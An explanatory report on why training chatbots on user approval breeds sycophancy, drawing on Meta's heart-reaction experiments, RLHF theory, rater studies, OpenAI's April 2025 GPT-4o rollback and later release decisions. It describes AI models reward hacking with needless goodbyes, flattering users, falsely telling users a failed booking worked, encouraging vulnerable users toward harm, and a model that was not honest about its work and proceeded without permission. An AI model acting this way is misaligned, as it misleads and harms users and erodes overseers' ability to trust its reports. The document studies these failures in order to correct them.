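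The predictor was even better at comparing whole models. The researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tested each version on real users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. A developer could use the predictor to spot an unpopular version before releasing it. But the researchers had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts. A model trained to score well on the predictor can learn to give answers that the predictor overrates, and the correlation may then break down.

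The reward model also had two faults that matter for safety. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety score to counteract the low scores. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

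Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The researchers measured both with reward models built from paid annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each score was applied to its own set of prompts, so these weights are not directly comparable to *w* in the toy example. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

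| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 percent rise means going from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,280. The 9.7 percent rise is less certain, with an error range of 0.7 to 18.7 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though some people give many more hearts than others.

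The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If the scores follow the usual formula for reward models, raters would prefer the original model's answers to the moderate version's about 52 percent of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56 percent. The loss is real, but users might not notice it in a single conversation.

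The models also learned to say "bye" more often, which is easier to interpret. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and did so again each time the user typed more. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

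Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from the moderate version and classed it as free of visible reward hacking. But it said "bye" almost three times as often as the original model. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Some of those questions were empty offers such as "How can I help you further?" Others might have been useful. In the Oxford study of medical advice, for example, people left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about.

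The models' tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The experiment shows reward hacking and some loss of helpfulness, but it does not establish sycophancy, because the researchers did not measure whether the models agreed with false claims more often.

### Why another Meta team was more cautious

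In March 2026, a different team at Meta described its work on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). The team had also trained models to predict users' reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They decided not to use these predictions directly in reinforcement learning because they had found four biases that a model could exploit.

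| What the team found | What a model could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| People often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then press it for the final answer | To give a long answer instead of asking |
| People tend to press it at the end of a conversation, among the thank-yous and good-nights | To flatter |
| Some uses, such as romantic role-play, get a different mix of thumbs from others, such as making pictures | To respond to the type of conversation, whatever the quality of the answer |
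| Reactions reflect how the user felt about earlier answers | To benefit from a good mood that the latest answer did not create |

The first bias may help explain why Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked fewer questions. The team links the second bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

Nie and colleagues still found a use for two of the signals, the thumbs-up and continuing the conversation. They had a model write several answers to each user message and ranked them, mainly with a reward model based on trained annotators' choices, with the predicted user reactions as extra scores. They then trained the next model to imitate the best answers. This optimizes the scores less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because the set of answers is fixed and the model doesn't keep searching for ways to score higher.

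Their twelfth version shows that annotators' judgments can mislead a model too. On prompts from users' conversations, the reward model scored this version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But in a live test, its users used it 2.9 percent less. On prompts from internal testers, this win rate was only 43.7 percent. The team concluded that the model had learned to get high scores from the reward model, and it now treats a win rate above 65 percent, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

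This team still sought approval, although it kept thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of reinforcement learning. Its stated goal was engagement, or how many people used the chatbots and how much they used them. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and the team tested new versions on users for a week at a time. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. Week-long tests cannot show whether the extra use was good for people.

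### How training turns a small preference into a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. In the simplest case, a user believes something false and the model can either agree or correct the mistake. Training changes the odds that it agrees:

odds after = odds before × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

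Here β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose the model agrees 20 percent of the time before training (odds of 0.25), and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction.

| β | How often the model agrees |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 75% |

If correcting the false belief scored 0.5 higher instead, the same training at β = 5 would cut agreement to 2 percent. A model that never agreed with the belief before training would not start to, because its odds of agreeing would be zero. Training amplifies tendencies the model already has, and the reward determines which ones.

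The reward depends in turn on what raters prefer, but counting how many of them like agreement is not enough to predict whether training will make the model agree more. Suppose the model could give one agreeing answer or any of ten corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60 percent of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they choose it over the agreeing answer 99 percent of the time. The tenth correction's high reward raises the average reward for correcting slightly above the reward for agreeing, so light training makes the model agree less.

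Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, that answer agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

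The reward models favoured answers that corrected the user on most of the prompts, so training on their scores would not make a model more sycophantic about everything. But the researchers found that one model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. They had instructed a model to agree or disagree when writing the test answers, which may therefore differ from those a chatbot would give without that instruction.

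They suggest, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions. Someone who asks a question based on a false belief is likely to hold that belief and may mark down an answer that contradicts it. An independent rater may know the belief is false. If this is right, training on hearts and thumbs is especially risky, because they nearly always come from the person who asked.

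### Do people prefer agreement?

Data on people's choices fit this suggestion but don't prove it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers from three collections of human preferences by how strongly each one agreed with the user. It then subtracted the share of pairs in which people chose the less agreeable answer from the share in which they chose the more agreeable one.

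| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is reasonable, since users are often right. The last column is more worrying. It covers cases where a good answer would object, such as when someone defends bad behaviour towards a friend. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with the user in these cases, while raters in the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured answers that did not. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to real user feedback. But the collections differ in their questions,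 models and instructions, any of which could explain the gap. The researchers did not train models on the data, so they don't know how much of the gap a model would learn.

People's choices can also be weakly held. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 recruited raters to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the study secretly swapped the answers, so that the rater was asked to explain choosing the one they had rejected. The raters noticed only 9 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One rater had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

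Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces. This experiment weakens a common check on ratings, which is to ask people for their reasons, because some of the reasons raters gave would have supported the opposite choice just as well. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference data is wrong, because developers don't swap people's choices. The raters also saw only one answer on the explanation page and had no personal stake in it, so a user asking about their own flight might well notice a swap.

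Unreliable choices matter more because developers can't easily detect them. Wu tested this by reversing some of the choices in a standard dataset before training reward models on it. With 10 percent reversed, accuracy on the usual check fell by less than one percentage point. With half reversed, the data contained no information about what people preferred, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked no better than picking at random. The reward model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to pick from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

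AI judges can't simply replace people. When Wu challenged 13 models about choices they had just made, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91 percent of the time.

### Where sycophancy begins

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training with human preferences, but that training comes late in a model's development. A developer usually starts by training a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. The model then learns from examples of good answers, and only after that from people's preferences between answers.

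*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each of these stages. The table shows the average for the three models, and higher figures mean more sycophancy. On the opinion test, 50 percent is neutral.

| What the model does | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandons a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
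| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test for one model, came from a final stage that used no human approval and rewarded answers a program could check. The models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples, so the example answers had more opportunity to shape them.

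These results don't fully rule out harm from training on human approval. Larger commercial models, already trained on preferences, had written many of the example answers, so the small models may have learned indirectly what raters liked. Preference training was also a small part of these models' development, so the study can't show what would happen if a company trained a model heavily on millions of users' reactions.

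In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have confused two behaviours. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". All the base models they tested did this, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable person's. The other is giving up an answer when the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers when told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often than its base model, including versions further trained only on example answers.

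Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models gave in more than later versions. But the two studies used very different tests. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a bare objection, while Yang and colleagues used written answers and a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations. Base models are also hard to test in conversation because they often produce malformed replies. So it is unclear how readily a base model gives in, but both studies found sycophancy in models that had not yet had preference training of their own.

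AI judges can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small model to score well on them. One set of instructions rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite instructions. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement. Training on 20 randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

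Some flattery arises only when people use the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the profile is added during use, changing how developers train on feedback would not remove it.

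### A warning from 2024

Before Meta published its experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had explored how badly such training could go. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to earn good ratings from users simulated by another model. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking system returned an error. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had worked.

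In another scenario, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A developer looking at average behaviour would have missed the harm to the people most at risk.

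The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward harmful answers and described the vulnerable ones as gullible, although they report that the model could target these users without that description. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real users would give it. The model is also small and old by now. The result is more useful today as a warning about remedies, because the two the researchers tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

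### Weighing the remedies

Han and colleagues suggest counting a heart only when the answer also has a high helpfulness score. In the toy example, a minimum quality of 0.7 would stop the flattering answer from getting any credit for approval, so the honest one would win at any weight. This could work well against pointless goodbyes, which are obviously unhelpful. The minimum limits how bad a popular answer can be, but approval can still decide among the answers that pass. For example, a more polished piece of flattery, with a quality of 0.72 and the same approval of 0.9, would beat the honest answer once *w* exceeded about 0.13.

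The remedy also depends on who measures quality. If the helpfulness score comes from raters who like agreement or miss errors, flattering answers will pass too easily. The developer needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as questions with known answers. Han and colleagues have not tested the idea, and instead reduced the weight on hearts in their own work.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from increasing agreement. In the earlier example it would be 0.5, and the model would still agree 20 percent of the time, however much the developer trained it. The penalty wouldn't lower that original rate, which matters if base models are already deferential. It also requires software that can recognise when the user is wrong and the model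 is agreeing. A model might learn to hint at agreement in ways the software misses, and faulty software could train it to contradict users who are right. The researchers derived this penalty without testing it, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder version reduced sycophancy.

Another approach is to have someone other than the user rate the conversation. An independent rater is less likely to share the user's mistake or enjoy the flattery, but often lacks information that the user has. A sensible compromise would be to have users judge whether an answer met their needs and others check whether it was true.

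Developers can also change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking whether people's choices favour agreement when the user needs correcting, and rebalancing the data if they do. Yang and colleagues would start earlier in training, with the text and example answers. Fixing only the reward can fail. When Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emojis by hiding them all from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

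The most cautious use of hearts may be to leave them out of training and use predicted hearts only to check new versions before release. Han and colleagues recommend doing this alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. But a company that rejects every version with fewer predicted hearts is still selecting for approval, only more slowly. A version that corrects more of its users' mistakes might well get fewer hearts, so if predicted hearts drop, the developer should read the conversations before deciding whether to block the release.

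## Why did users' approval not warn OpenAI about the April 2025 ChatGPT update?

Users' approval did not warn OpenAI because users liked the update's main fault. In April 2025 the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people and agreed with them more than before. The users who tried it before release preferred it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt wrong.

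OpenAI published a short account within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a later New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. OpenAI knows the details but was explaining its own mistake. The newspaper's sources had less reason to protect the company, though readers can't check what they said.

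### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff monitored usage and read users' feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

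About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What OpenAI had changed

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

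According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler newspaper account, OpenAI's teams found that they had given too much weight in training to conversations that users liked. Two employees named other problems at the time, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the system message used at launch had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, who led work on the model's behaviour, said the company had used feedback with too little nuance.

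Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the update gives the weight of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, or reports what happened when the company trained the model without them. In its experiment with hearts, Meta changed only the weight on the hearts, so that experiment is better evidence of what training on approval does than the April case, which is more useful as evidence of how a company decides to release a model.

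### Four kinds of check

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some said it felt slightly off |
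| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether it would help malicious users, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| A/B tests | Thumbs, choices between two answers, and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had written in its Model Spec that the model should avoid it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI tested for hallucinations and deception, but mostly used those results to track progress rather than to block a launch.

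The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by how many it got. The test's other two measures used different data, but a flattering model could do well on those too.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

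### What the newspaper's sources add

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested the best few on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had brought in an outside company to measure usage in early 2023, which was controversial among staff who cared more about research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

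OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But in autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more, but it makes frequent use a doubtful sign that a chatbot is doing people good.

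OpenAI and some of its employees differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that HH had seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

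Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not mention it in their formal test reports. The difference still matters because it is easier to excuse OpenAI for overruling a vague complaint about tone than for overruling a warning about a named fault that its own rules forbid. On either account, OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was still working on its own.

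### Users on both sides

Users' ratings helped to cause the problem because they favoured the flattering version. As soon as everyone had that version, users helped to expose the problem by complaining publicly that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up.

OpenAI has not published data that would explain why users' reaction changed, but part of the reason may be that the people who complained were not the ones who had approved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who hated the update as OpenAI's most vocal users, so most people may have gone on liking it. Users were also judging different things. Someone who presses thumbs-up is reacting to one answer, and one compliment is pleasant. After a weekend of compliments, the same person may have seen strangers post the same praise for terrible ideas and realised that it meant nothing. This fits OpenAI's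 admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had an earlier warning in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from delighted users. The users said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. A system that sorted feedback into positive and negative would have counted these emails as praise, but Altman read them and asked his staff to look into it.

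The public complaints led OpenAI to remove only the worst of the flattery. OpenAI said the version it restored was more balanced. But that version dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Few people seem to have demanded an earlier version, perhaps because milder flattery is less annoying.

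The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and a collection of cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. But OpenAI was unlikely to spot the pattern itself, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

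### Why people rate flattery highly

The April testers' preference for a flattering model seems to be common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

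The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where they were at fault, then read an answer that either endorsed what they had done or disagreed with it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others got one that disapproved.

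The table gives the difference that sycophancy made on seven-point scales.

| What participants reported | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

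A developer who measured only the outcomes in the last two rows would have released the sycophantic chatbot. The outcome in the second row mostly affects someone other than the user, such as a sister who never gets an apology. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those a chatbot had disagreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those a chatbot had endorsed.

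Participants seldom seem to have recognised the sycophancy, and often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues also tried giving the answers a colder tone and telling some people that a human had written them. People trusted the supposed human more, but neither change affected how strongly the answers influenced their judgment of the dispute. A developer that made its model less gushing but left it just as agreeable would therefore probably get fewer complaints without reducing the harm.

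The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral version, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers had found that readers often took "neutral" answers as agreement. They could not know who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support. Apart from the letters, they measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, not whether anyone made up with a friend.

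### How users notice sycophancy

Users can tell when a chatbot is flattering them, but usually not from reading one answer alone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The posts date from July to December 2025, so they do not cover the April complaints.

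The flattery was easiest to spot in stock praise, such as "Beautiful" at the start of an answer to a programming question. Some users tested for it. One who was running a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, asked it again with a different slant to see if the answer flipped, or pretended to be somebody else. To try any of this, users had to suspect that something was wrong, and a person who is enjoying the praise has little reason to check. One user said they had lost all motivation for a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's flattery.

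Users' memories of how a model behaved are a less reliable guide. One user recalled that GPT-4o's April release was objective and that versions after May became too agreeable. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that an April update was sycophantic and that it withdrew the update within days.

Some people notice the affirmation and want it. Users who were isolated or dealing with trauma said that ChatGPT's support had helped them, and some credited it with saving their lives. By a rough count, 9.96 percent of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.46 percent was negative. Noshin and colleagues got these figures by matching words against a list of emotional terms, which can't reliably detect sarcasm, so the closeness of the two figures means little. They also found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy. People who never noticed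 it wouldn't have posted about it, so the study can't show what share of users notice it.

### Bad feedback or the wrong measurement?

The April case could suggest that user feedback is useless for safety, or that OpenAI used it badly. A simple calculation helps to separate the two. Suppose one update in five makes a model noticeably more sycophantic, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds:

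odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the update is sycophantic ÷ chance if it is not)

The percentages here are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if sycophantic | Chance if not | Odds after | Probability that it is sycophantic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users prefer the update | 90% | 60% | 0.375 | 27% |
| Expert testers object | 60% | 15% | 1 | 50% |
| Both, if unrelated | 54% | 9% | 1.5 | 60% |

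If people tend to prefer flattery, as Cheng and colleagues found, developers should be slightly more suspicious of sycophancy when an update wins an A/B test. The win is still evidence that the update is better in other ways. OpenAI's mistake was to let users' approval outweigh the testers' objection, even though that approval could not show that the testers were wrong.

That judgment is easier in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has described testers' misgivings about only one of them. If the testers had also disliked several updates that turned out well, their opinion would have been much weaker evidence than it appears in the table. A company that stopped whenever an employee felt uneasy might never release anything. But short of cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it for a few days and tested the specific thing that bothered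 the testers.

OpenAI's next big release is good evidence that the company missed the problem in April because of what it measured. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company again ran early A/B tests, but this time it checked a random sample of the model's answers for sycophancy. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The same kind of experiment that missed the problem in April could measure it in August because OpenAI examined the answers as well as whether people liked them.

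In a test with fixed conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Some of this improvement could be reward hacking, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The live sample is more convincing, unless OpenAI scored it in the same way.

User feedback probably made the model worse when OpenAI used it as a reward in training, and it was misleading as a reason to launch. Users' public complaints did reveal the problem within days, but only after OpenAI had released the update to everyone.

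### The new release rules

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

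OpenAI soon applied at least part of this to a small change, making GPT-5 warmer after people complained that it was too formal. The change added touches such as "Good question". A user quoted the announcement in a forum thread, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, including OpenAI's statement that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI has also widened its tests, adding one for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers a model launched on 3 October 2025.

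OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Four employees told the New York Times that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal by making its product more useful, but users gained through flattery would also count towards it.

The clearest public sign that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch came in September 2026. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, which users would probably have welcomed, but it was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deception was on OpenAI's list from May 2025, though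 Pearl doesn't say whether those rules led to the decision, and the reasons reported don't include sycophancy. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

### Protests over GPT-4o

Some users had complained about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but users also protested when OpenAI tried to withdraw the model. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that these customers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and said their feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

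In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and it went ahead despite users' objections. Users planned street protests at the company's offices (PiunikaWeb, 2026), and the #keep4o campaign called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition and that several wrongful-death lawsuits name the model. Some users began building their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

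The protesters had reasons besides flattery for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of their posts, found users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. Others objected to losing a choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studied a larger collection of posts, classed about 10 percent as being about users' rights and how companies should govern AI.

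These posts are good evidence of what people lost when OpenAI withdrew the model, but weak evidence of whether it was safe for them. The participants who preferred sycophantic advice in the *Science* experiments would probably have objected to losing it too. OpenAI could at least give people time to move their work and let them choose a friendly tone, without bringing back a model that agreed with them when they were wrong.

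## How can users' reports become evidence of harm?

Users' reports become evidence of harm when someone compares them with the number of people using the system, accounts for some users being more likely to report than others, and checks the suspected harm in another way. Without those steps, complaints can suggest that a problem exists, but not how common it is or whether it is growing.

### From reports to rates

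The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × share of uses that cause harm × share of harmed users who report

Suppose 1 million people use a chatbot in March, it harms 1 in 1,000 of them, and 2 percent of those harmed report it. The developer gets 20 reports. If it gets 60 in April, the count alone doesn't show whether the chatbot has three times as many users, has become three times as harmful, or is reported more often because a newspaper told people where to complain. The count also doesn't measure severity. One report of a wrong insulin dose matters more than 60 reports of a bad recipe, so the developer should count different harms separately and read the severe reports one by one.

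Comparing groups raises the same problem. If a group makes up 10 percent of users and sends 25 percent of reports, its reports per head compared with everyone else's are:

(25 ÷ 10) ÷ (75 ÷ 90) = 3

Whether its members really have three times as many problems depends on how readily they report them.

| How likely the group's members are to report a problem | True ratio of problems per head |
| --- | --- |
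| Half as likely as others | 6 |
| Equally likely | 3 |
| Twice as likely | 1.5 |
| Three times as likely | 1 |

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate growth in harm from growth in use for one serious problem. They estimated how often Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. By their estimates, such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the conversations fell from 60 percent to 33 percent.

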